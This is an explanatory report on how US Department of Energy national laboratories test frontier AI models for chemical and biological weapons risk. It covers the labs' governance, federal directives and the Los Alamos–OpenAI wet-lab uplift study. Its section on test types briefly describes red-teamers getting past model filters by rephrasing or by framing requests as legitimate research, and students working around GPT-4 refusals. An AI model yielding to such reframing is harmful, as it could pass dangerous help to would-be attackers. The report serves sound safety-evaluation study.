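# US Department of Energy national laboratories in the testing of AI models for chemical and biological risk

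## What are the national laboratories, and how is an AI model tested for chemical or biological risk?

The United States Department of Energy owns 17 research laboratories, known as the national laboratories. Since 2024 some of them have helped test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to find out whether these models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. In the best-known case, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico watched ten people with no laboratory experience attempt a biology procedure, half of them with help from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Most of the public evidence comes from Los Alamos and concerns biology rather than chemistry.

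### Who owns the laboratories and who runs them

The government owns all 17 laboratories but runs only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), as its then director Anderson noted in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*. The Department of Energy hires a contractor to manage each of the others and employ its staff. The contractor may be a university, a non-profit, a company or a consortium of these. The Department gives two main reasons for this arrangement on its page *Office of Laboratory Policy*. Contractors can attract scientists who would probably not work for a government laboratory, and the Department can replace a contractor without breaking up the laboratory.

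Ten of the 17 laboratories report to the Department's Office of Science, which pays for basic research. Three report to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department responsible for nuclear weapons, and the remaining four to other offices. Congress created NNSA in 2000. The law combined three existing offices of the Department, which dealt with weapons, non-proliferation and naval reactors, into one semi-autonomous agency (Phippen, 2023, *National Nuclear Security Administration*). Its administrator is also an under secretary of the Department.

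The three NNSA laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They answer to NNSA because their main work is nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear core of every US warhead, and Sandia engineers weapon components and systems. The 2025 staff numbers below come from *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

| Laboratory | State | Permanent staff | Contractor |
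|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | New Mexico | 12,800 | Triad National Security (Battelle Memorial Institute, Texas A&M University, University of California) |
| Lawrence Livermore | California | 8,600 | Lawrence Livermore National Security (Bechtel, University of California, Battelle and others) |
| Sandia | New Mexico and California | 14,200 | A subsidiary of Honeywell |

Federal oversight on the spot is thin by comparison. In 2023, by Phippen's count, 98 NNSA employees supervised the contract at Los Alamos.

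The Congressional Research Service lists four missions for NNSA: maintaining the warhead stockpile, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, countering nuclear and radiological terrorism, and supplying reactors to the navy. The list does not include chemical or biological weapons. But the laboratories are also tasked with applying their science to other national problems, and they have the means to do so. Because the United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, the laboratories vouch for the warheads through computer simulation and experiments. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the high-performance computers and skilled workforce this requires in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026).

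### How a weapons laboratory came to do biology

Los Alamos took up biology to understand the effects of radiation. By the time of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, doctors had linked radiation to cancer, but nobody understood the mechanism or knew whether people could pass the damage on to their children. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Department's predecessor, was responsible for finding out. *The Blueprint of Living Things* (McDonald, 2026), an article in the laboratory's own magazine, describes how the Los Alamos chemist Wright Langham built "Plastic Man", a life-sized dummy containing real bone and tissue samples, to study whole-body exposure. Deaven and Moyzis, two of the laboratory's genome scientists, date its interest in genetics to its very early days. After biologists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, research on radiation damage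 moved from tissues to cells, and then to molecules.

The work produced tools that had many other uses. In the 1960s Mack Fulwyler, at Los Alamos, made a device that counted and sorted single cells, the forerunner of a machine now common in medical laboratories. In 1979 the physicist Walter Goad and his team began a database of published DNA sequences. The database, later named GenBank, stayed at Los Alamos until 1992, when it moved to the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. It now holds more than 4.7 billion sequences. Lawrence Livermore (LLNL) had a charter from 1963 to study how environmental radiation affects human health, and by the early 1980s its scientists were examining how radiation and chemicals mutate DNA. The two laboratories then worked together to sort human chromosomes and supply copies to researchers elsewhere.

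When a group of scientists met in Santa Fe in March 1986 to discuss sequencing the entire human genome, most people thought the project was too expensive and technically out of reach, but the weapons laboratories already had much of the equipment. The Department of Energy started a pilot project in 1987. Dozens of scientists wrote letters opposing it, some because they thought much of the genome was junk. The National Institutes of Health still became a partner in 1988, and the Human Genome Project finished in 2003, two years early, with Los Alamos responsible for chromosome 16 and parts of chromosome 5.

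The same methods work on microbes. Los Alamos scientists started a database of HIV sequences in 1986 and later added others for influenza, ebolavirus and the virus that causes COVID-19. They now analyse sequences from sources such as wastewater to look for new pathogens. A laboratory that does this employs people who know how dangerous organisms behave and how biologists handle them, and testing AI models requires the same knowledge.

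### What the worry is

Governments can control the fissile material needed for a nuclear weapon, but biology has no equivalent material to control. In the Los Alamos paper on the ChatGPT experiment, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that biological threats start from material abundant in nature and that someone with modest resources can work on it with common equipment. They consider the skill to carry out a complex procedure one of the main remaining barriers. An AI model that gave people this skill would lower that barrier.

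Much of the dispute about AI and biological weapons depends on the difference between knowledge and skill. A beginner can look up in a textbook the temperature at which a harmless gut bacterium grows best, but the book is much less help in pouring off the liquid above a pellet of cells without losing the pellet, or in judging by eye that a culture has gone wrong. Know-how of this sort, which people gain by doing and find hard to write down, is called tacit knowledge. Much of it is used in wet labs, where people handle liquids, chemicals and living material.

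Tacit knowledge is hard to write down, but one way a model trained largely on text can supply it is by troubleshooting. A beginner describes what went wrong, and the model suggests likely causes, much as an experienced colleague would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that general-purpose models can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, along with instructions and help with laboratory errors. It adds that some experts therefore think weapons development has become somewhat easier than it was with the internet alone. The comparison with the internet is important because an attacker without a chatbot still has search engines, published papers and instruction videos.

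Uplift is the usual word for how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources alone, usually the internet. If 30 of 100 beginners complete a procedure with the internet alone and 45 of another 100 complete it with the internet and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The 45 percent alone is a poor measure of the model's effect, since most of those people might have managed without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

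Some sources use "uplift" differently or avoid it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, applies "capability uplift" to the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. This is a property of the AI system and can be measured without human users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Romero-Severson and colleagues find the notion poorly defined. They use "real uplift" to mean that a model raises a person's practical skill at the bench, as opposed to what the person knows or can plan on paper.

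### Four kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* names three kinds of test for biological risk: benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. Governments also use a fourth kind, classified evaluations.

A benchmark is a set of hundreds or thousands of questions that testers put to a model, usually automatically, before counting the right answers. A harmless example is which of four temperatures suits baker's yeast best. Because every model gets the same questions, testers can compare models with one another and over time, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* treats as the purpose of the method. Benchmarks are also cheap enough to repeat for each new model.

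The questions often serve as proxies for dangerous knowledge. WMDP-Bio, a widely used set, covers harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, and testers assume that a model's grasp of one indicates its grasp of the other. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which used WMDP-Bio, acknowledges that multiple-choice formats have known limits but defends them as standardised and easy to run at scale. Published questions may also appear in a model's training data, so OpenAI kept one set private. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it wrote the set with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and the questions cover things people normally learn only from specialists in the field or by trying the procedure themselves. Every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score for PhD-level experts, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

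These impressive scores on questions about tacit knowledge show that a model can pick out the right advice when somebody has already framed the problem and listed the options. Testing the model alone cannot establish whether a beginner would know what to ask, understand the reply and carry out the advice skillfully.

In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous answers out of a model. To take a harmless example, if a developer has told its model never to explain how to make a certain dye, a chemist might spend an afternoon rephrasing the request until the model explains it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites real cases in which researchers got past a model's filters, for instance by presenting a request as legitimate research. Unlike an exam, red-teaming lets the expert follow up a vague answer to find out whether the model knows more.

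A single success in red-teaming proves that a weakness exists, but a failure proves little, because a different expert, or the same one with another week, might have succeeded. The method is also biased, because an expert can recognise a correct answer and correct a slightly wrong one, while the novice whom people worry about can do neither. Red-teamers also have to be clear about whether they are testing a model's safeguards or its underlying capability. The two tests can give opposite results, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

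Only the third kind of test, the uplift trial, measures how people perform. Its strongest form is the randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns participants to work with or without the model. A harmless version would ask forty office workers to grow a clean colony of yeast, twenty with a chatbot and the internet and twenty with only the internet. Random assignment keeps the more motivated or skilled volunteers from ending up mostly in one group, at least when the groups are large enough.

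Some trials use only written or computer tasks and others take place in a wet lab, and their results so far differ. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models substantially raised novices' performance on computer-based tasks, often to expert level or above. The paper infers that models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. That seems fair for expertise, but the tasks involved no physical lab work, so they cannot establish it for tacit knowledge. Wet-lab evidence that models help novices is weaker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a randomised study in which 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks that modelled parts of a virus-engineering workflow. Access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' completion of the tasks, though they got somewhat further through the intermediate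 steps. Models have improved since, and the same review cites newer work in which frontier models gave accurate guidance on a procedure of concern, but that does not show that a novice could complete it.

Researchers who run such trials cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy task, a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. When Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced its work with OpenAI, it promised to use proxy materials and a safe protocol made up of standard laboratory steps. A good proxy is hard to choose. If it is too easy, most people succeed with the internet alone and the trial has no room to detect uplift. If it resembles the dangerous procedure too little, even a clear result may not be evidence about weapons. The choice of volunteers also matters, because the gain may depend on what a person already knows. A trained chemist working in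 biology could gain more from a model than a complete beginner. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that a trial takes weeks to months from design to interpretation, and conclude that nobody can run one for every new release.

A classified evaluation differs from the other three kinds more in its conditions than in its method. Cleared staff run it on secure systems, and the questions, answers or results are secret. The test itself could be an exam, a red-teaming session or, in principle, a trial with volunteers. In outline, a cleared specialist might ask a model to find the mistake in a procedure, then check its reply against a classified document. Because the test is secret, there is less need for stand-ins. Testers can ask about real weapons and compare the answers with what the government knows, whereas the writer of a public exam has to avoid questions whose answers would themselves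 be instructions. However, outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge the quality of its questions. They have to rely on the government or the company to report how a model did, and sometimes neither does.

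## Who gave the laboratories this job, and who directs it?

In October 2023, President Biden assigned the Department of Energy to test AI models for chemical and biological risk. Over the next thirteen months, several more documents divided the work between departments. President Trump has since withdrawn both of Biden's directives, which leaves an interagency taskforce and a non-binding agreement between two departments.

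### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order binds federal agencies, but a later president can revoke it without Congress's approval. Section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models (Federal Register, 2023). The Department had to carry out the plan as far as the law and its budget allowed. The order defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for rigorous, transparent and repeatable testing, so it can be a secure computer system as well as a wet lab.

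The tools had to measure, at a minimum, how well a model could produce dangerous output in six areas: nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, biology, chemistry, critical infrastructure and energy security. Energy therefore had a mandate for biology and chemistry from the beginning, even though neither is one of NNSA's four missions. Biden allowed Energy to do the work only to guard against these threats. It had to develop guardrails as well as tests, and its tools had to suit models somewhat more capable than those available at the time. Biden also told the Secretary to consult AI companies, universities and outside testers.

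While Energy had to build tools that could detect chemical and biological risks, two other departments received related tasks. Homeland Security had 180 days to study how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, especially biological ones, and how serious the risks were. It led the study but had to consult Energy, and it had to recommend rules to the President. Commerce had to work through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, to write red-teaming guidelines for companies and start work on benchmarks, especially for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

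Developers of the largest AI models had to give Commerce the results of their own red-teaming, including any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, this rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither the rule nor Energy's instructions required companies to hand over their models for government testing.

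Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, 2025). The revocation removed the instruction but did not undo whatever Energy had already built. In a second order, published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025), Trump directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110, and directed the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. He mentioned no specific Energy programme, so it is unclear from the order whether the testing tools survived.

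### The agreement between Energy and Commerce

By then Energy had a second basis for the work, an agreement with Commerce set out in the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding*. Geraldine Richmond, an under secretary at Energy, signed it on 22 July 2024, and Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, signed on 22 August. Jill Hruby, the administrator of NNSA, also signed, and her consent mattered because the three weapons laboratories answer to her agency. Commerce acted mainly through the US AI Safety Institute, a centre it had recently set up within NIST to evaluate advanced models.

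Energy offered its specialists, its supercomputers and classified cloud systems that Commerce staff could use if they had the right clearance and a need to know. At the time, its laboratories ran four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. Commerce took on negotiations with AI companies so that both departments would get access to models through one channel. It also offered to connect Energy with foreign governments and outside testers.

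Energy intends to "lead" classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats. For chemical and biological threats, it intends only to "perform" classified and unclassified evaluations, before and after a model's release. Commerce leads unclassified evaluations on subjects that include chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Neither department has the lead on classified chemical and biological tests.

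The public announcement gave a somewhat stronger impression of Energy's role. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) lists classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks among the key focus areas, and a reader could easily conclude that Energy was in charge of them. The announcement came out on 30 October, more than two months after the last dated signature on the memorandum.

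Under the agreement, laboratory staff take part at the direction of Energy or NNSA and within the terms of their laboratory's management contract. Commerce deals with the laboratories through Energy's program offices, so a Commerce official who wanted a Los Alamos biologist to help with a test would have to ask Energy.

The agreement is a statement of intent. It creates no legal obligations and transfers no money, each department pays its own costs, and either can leave with thirty days' notice. Both remain free to work with others, so a laboratory can deal directly with an AI company, as Los Alamos did with OpenAI. On paper, the agreement has still proved more durable than the presidential documents. Its preamble cites Order 14110, but its legal authority comes from the departments' own statutes, so revoking the order did not end it. It runs until August 2029 unless one of the departments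 withdraws.

### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), issued on 24 October and known as NSM-25, divided the testing more formally. Section 3.3 made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers on voluntary testing. It also assigned the tests by subject, mostly as Energy and Commerce had agreed two months earlier.

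| Kind of test | Energy–Commerce agreement (August 2024) | NSM-25 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological, unclassified | Commerce leads; Energy also performs tests | AI Safety Institute leads |
| Chemical and biological, classified | Energy performs tests; no lead | No single lead; Energy, Homeland Security and the institute plan together |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy leads | Energy leads, mainly through NNSA |
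| Cyber, classified | Not covered | National Security Agency (NSA) |

Biden gave the Department of Energy detailed orders on nuclear risk. Within 120 days, the department had to seek to develop the ability to rapidly test a model's nuclear and radiological capabilities on classified and unclassified systems, using automated questions and an interface for human red-teamers. Within 180 days, it had to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model at a suitable classification level. It then had to report to the President at least once a year, with a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting.

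He assigned classified chemical and biological tests much more loosely, giving the duty to advance them to "the United States Government" as a whole. Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to develop a roadmap for them, in consultation with the Defense Department and others. Homeland Security would supply information about threats, assess whether proposed tests were feasible and help interpret the results. Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project with the expertise and facilities to run classified tests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) describes the same division for biology. Energy would provide the facilities and many of the specialists, but it had no authority over Homeland Security or the AI Safety Institute.

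The instructions for the roadmap suggest why the government moved more slowly here. The three agencies had to consider the scope and priority of the tests, the protection of secret information, and safeguards to keep the tests from being mistaken for weapons work. The United States belongs to treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, yet a government scientist who checks whether a model gives correct advice on making one has to know the correct advice. This is less of a concern when testing models for nuclear risk, because the United States openly keeps nuclear weapons.

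It is not known whether the agencies wrote the roadmap. It was due in May 2025 and the Energy Department's pilot project in July 2025, both after Trump took office. Biden had required the agencies to share the roadmap with the President's national security adviser but had not asked them to publish it, so the lack of a public document is weak evidence about whether they wrote it.

NSM-25 stayed in force for more than sixteen months after Order 14110 ended. Trump replaced it in the first week of June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 together with "associated guidance". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, also describes NSM-25 as replaced. The Energy–Commerce agreement probably does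 not count as associated guidance, because the departments signed it before NSM-25 existed and under their own statutes.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

While NSM-25 was still in force, the AI Safety Institute set up the body that brought in more than half of the national laboratories. On 20 November 2024 it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with itself in the chair. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names ten laboratories:

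- Argonne
- Brookhaven
- Idaho
- Lawrence Berkeley
- Lawrence Livermore
- Los Alamos
- Oak Ridge
- Pacific Northwest
- Sandia
- Savannah River

The founding members include all three NNSA laboratories and seven that report to other parts of the Energy Department. The others are the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the National Institutes of Health, which are part of the health department.

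Taskforce members agreed to contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Their work was to cover chemical and biological security as well as nuclear and radiological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) presented the taskforce as an opportunity to evaluate models before companies deploy them. The founding announcement contained no budget or timetable and did not assign subjects to particular laboratories. Membership therefore shows that a laboratory was available for chemical or biological testing, not that it did any.

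In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The TRAINS taskforce had kept expanding under CAISI and included participants from more than ten agencies, according to a note that NIST added on 4 May 2026 to its copy of the taskforce's founding announcement.

That note was written a month before Trump withdrew NSM-25, which the founding announcement had cited as the direction behind the taskforce. The withdrawal did not necessarily end TRAINS, because Commerce can hold meetings with other agencies without a presidential memorandum and NSPM-11 does not mention the taskforce.

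By October 2026 the centre's initials had become CAISSI. A few weeks earlier Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* explains. The centre also uses tests of chemical risk from outside the laboratories. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, in late October through a partnership with the centre. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

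### The directives of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, days before he replaced NSM-25, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that created a government process for testing frontier models. The order deals only with cyber capabilities. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

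This order gives the Department of Energy no named role. The three lead agencies must consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, but not the Secretary of Energy. The laboratories could take part only under a general phrase about coordination with other agencies "as appropriate". The testing framework that followed in August 2026 is unpublished, so it is not possible to check whether anyone used that phrase to include them.

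NSPM-11 gives Energy several tasks, mostly concerning the government's own use of AI and protecting American technology. Energy helps plan computing facilities for national security, including a test range for AI, and helps agencies share data and models. It also joins partnerships that aim to protect AI companies from theft and may include joint red-team exercises. These provisions might give the laboratories some testing to do, but none of them mentions chemical or biological weapons or repeats the assignment of nuclear tests to Energy. Trump also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain assignments that the public text omits.

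Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two June directives as a shift towards caution after the administration had left AI companies fairly free. That is reasonable for cyber risk, but for chemical and biological risk the published record is evidence of the opposite, because Trump withdrew the last presidential document that assigned such tests and did not replace it with anything comparable.

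Energy's main AI assignment is now the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, rather than testing models for risk. Trump made the Secretary of Energy responsible for the mission in a November 2025 order, published in the Federal Register. The mission includes biology. ExecutiveGov reports that Energy is investing more than $500 million over five years in cell research with the National Institutes of Health and the research organisation Biohub, to build data for predictive models of living cells. The laboratories that have been available to test AI models for biological risk are thus also helping to build AI models for biology.

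### Testing without control over release

No document in this series gave a laboratory, or the Department of Energy, the power to stop a company from releasing a model. The laboratories measure what a model can do and advise on what the result means. The company decides whether to release the model, which also depends on the model's benefits, its safeguards and what rival models already offer.

Suppose a chemist at Lawrence Livermore finds, in a classified test, that an unreleased model reliably corrects mistakes a novice would miss in a dangerous procedure. Under NSM-25, Energy had to share the result with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days of finishing the test. If the institute or another agency judged that the model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would inform the developer and could recommend ways to reduce the risk. The developer might then add filters,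 delay the release or go ahead as planned. Since June 2026, no published presidential document has required these steps, though Energy and Commerce still have their agreement to exchange information about evaluations.

The chemist's finding could therefore matter a great deal or very little, depending on the company. Testers also need the company's goodwill to see a model before release, because that access is voluntary, so both departments have a reason to keep the arrangement comfortable for developers. Trump explicitly ruled out a stronger version in the June 2026 order, whose section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

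Voluntary schemes can still put pressure on companies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a developer that stays out of the new cyber framework may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or early access to other companies' models. They add that the framework could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Some commentators fear that outcome, while others think a voluntary approach is too weak for the threats that certain models present. But the framework covers cyber capabilities, so a company whose model raised only chemical or biological concerns would feel less of this pressure.

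### Bills that would put Energy in charge

Several members of Congress have tried to give Energy a firmer role. An early proposal, the TEST AI Act of 2023, would have had NIST and Energy build testbeds together. Senator Luján's office's *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023) argues for using the laboratories on the grounds that Energy has the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency and is the only one with the computing power and data to build and test advanced systems. This is a sponsor's publicity, and it compares Energy only with other agencies, not with the AI companies. In July 2024 members of Congress proposed a Department of Energy AI Act, which would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years and required the Department to evaluate AI risks. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, lists that bill as defunct.

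The most far-reaching bill came a year later, on 29 September 2025, when Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the Secretary of Energy to establish, within 90 days of enactment, a programme of standardised and classified tests for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold also used in Biden's reporting rule. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) described the bill as a sign that both parties still wanted to address the gravest risks of AI, even as the White House warned that regulation could hold back innovation.

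Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds. Anyone who released a covered system without taking part would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The tests would estimate the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including loss of control and a foreign adversary or terrorist group using a system as a weapon. The bill does not name chemical or biological weapons, but they would fit under the second kind.

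Even this bill would not give Energy a veto over releases. It would ban release only by developers that refuse to take part or to supply what the Secretary asks for, so a company that cooperated fully could still lawfully release its model after an alarming report. Within 360 days, Energy would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, possibly including licences, and Congress would decide whether to adopt it. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a tracking page, showed no further action as of June 2026.

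## What did Los Alamos and OpenAI test, and what did they find?

On 10 July 2024, twelve days before the first official signed the Energy–Commerce agreement dividing up the work of testing AI models, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced that they would study whether a frontier model could help people do biology in the laboratory. Los Alamos scientists Romero-Severson, Harvey, Generous and Mach published the experiment in December 2025. They gave ten beginners a harmless three-day procedure. Three of the five who had ChatGPT completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the gap was one person.

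### OpenAI's written test of GPT-4

The partners presented the experiment as a continuation of OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published in January 2024. In that study, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 gave people better access to dangerous information than the internet already did. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Each person had up to five hours to write answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon.

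Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that also worked on OpenAI's private question set, designed the tasks and marked the answers out of ten, without knowing which answers came from people who had the model. Accuracy measured whether an answer contained the key steps, and completeness measured whether it contained the small practical details needed to carry them out. Each task dealt with a different organism, so that nobody could learn a whole method from the test. Every participant passed a criminal background check and signed a non-disclosure agreement. The biologists also worked under supervision at a secure site, without their phones.

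People with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average:

| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance. OpenAI set a stricter standard for each comparison because it had compared the groups on many measures, and with enough comparisons one will look significant by luck. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had measured nothing else. The model did not make people noticeably faster, and nobody came up with much that was new. On two of the five tasks, though, students with GPT-4 did about as well as biologists who had only the internet.

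The table shows a larger gain for experts than for students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI gave the biologists a special research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals. By OpenAI's rough count, about 10% of student conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1% of the biologists' conversations. The students' smaller gain may therefore reflect the safeguards more than what a student can do with good advice. The gain in completeness is also open to doubt because, as OpenAI acknowledged, it may reflect a chatbot's tendency to write long lists, while a person searching the web may find a detail and not write it down.

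OpenAI summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift". It was more confident about an incidental finding, that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than its researchers had expected. Because biological terrorism has nonetheless been rare, OpenAI concluded that the obstacle was more likely to be access to a laboratory or the expertise to work in one, which a written test cannot measure.

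In a later test with the same limitation, OpenAI gave similar written tasks to people using GPT-4o, a newer model that handles speech and images as well as text, and rated the model's biological risk as low.

### What the partners announced

In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced plans to move the test from written tasks to laboratory work. OpenAI (2024) gave the example of mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass and is much easier to describe than to do properly with real samples.

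The study was also to be new in testing GPT-4o's ability to see and talk. Beginners using a text-only chatbot have to describe their problem in words they may not know, but OpenAI pointed out that they could show GPT-4o their equipment through a camera and ask what to do next. The partners also planned to test a real-time voice system that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI listed three possible proxy tasks for the lab bench: putting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells, and separating cells, for instance in a centrifuge. The team would measure how much GPT-4o improved people's success and accuracy. The study would follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding how to respond to them.

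OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory described their joint project differently. OpenAI called it a bioscience research partnership and talked about drug trials and cancer screening, while Los Alamos announced a project to make frontier models safer. OpenAI promised to test both experts and novices. Los Alamos mentioned only expert participants, although it said in the same announcement that nobody had yet assessed how such models could lower the barrier for non-experts. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*, published the same day, came closest to describing what the laboratory eventually did. It reported that the initial experiment would help someone who might have no skill in molecular biology to make genetically engineered bacteria produce insulin.

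Los Alamos ran the work through a new group, which it called the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group (AIRTAG). OpenAI and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Partners With Los Alamos Lab to Save Us From AI* called it the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group, which has the same acronym. The group's job was to work out strategies for understanding the benefits of AI tools, reducing their risks and deploying them securely. Nick Generous, a deputy group leader at Los Alamos who spoke for the project in both announcements, later co-wrote the paper with three others.

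In its announcement, Los Alamos also overstated the earlier evidence. It reported that in previous evaluations "the research team" had found that GPT-4 gave a mild uplift in information that could lead to biological threats, but left out OpenAI's "at most" and its warning that the gain was too small to be conclusive. Readers could also take "the research team" to mean Los Alamos scientists, though Axios correctly credited the work to OpenAI's researchers.

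Los Alamos told Gizmodo that the study was meant to test whether AI could help people learn to carry out a laboratory procedure, which it compared to learning to kick a soccer ball. It called the study its first pilot evaluation and hoped to learn how AI could help science and whether it would help someone with bad intentions.

### The experiment

The team recruited ten Los Alamos employees with varied backgrounds who had never worked in a wet lab. It randomly assigned five to a control group that could use the internet but not ChatGPT. The other five could use both, with ChatGPT running o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. The team also encouraged them to use deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research budget, and OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT.

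Calling the model "o1" is slightly misleading, because deep research ran on an early version of o3, the model that followed o1, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Participants who used deep research were therefore getting help from two models, and the published results do not separate the two models' effects. The final trial probably took place in the first half of 2025. OpenAI published the card in February 2025, around the time it was making deep research available, and by the start of July Los Alamos was describing the bench work as finished.

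The task was to make a harmless strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* produce proinsulin, the substance that the body turns into insulin. The team supplied a ready-made piece of DNA carrying the gene. Over three days, each participant had to:

- get the DNA into the bacteria and grow colonies from the cells that had taken it up
- grow some of those bacteria in liquid and switch the gene on
- collect the cells and prepare a sample for testing

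Mass spectrometry then showed whether the sample really contained proinsulin.

This task is a reasonable proxy because the hard part is the handling. A beginner has to measure tiny volumes, keep out stray microbes and judge whether a culture is growing properly, and working with a dangerous organism takes the same skills. The DNA came ready-made, so the study did not test whether ChatGPT could help a beginner design or obtain it.

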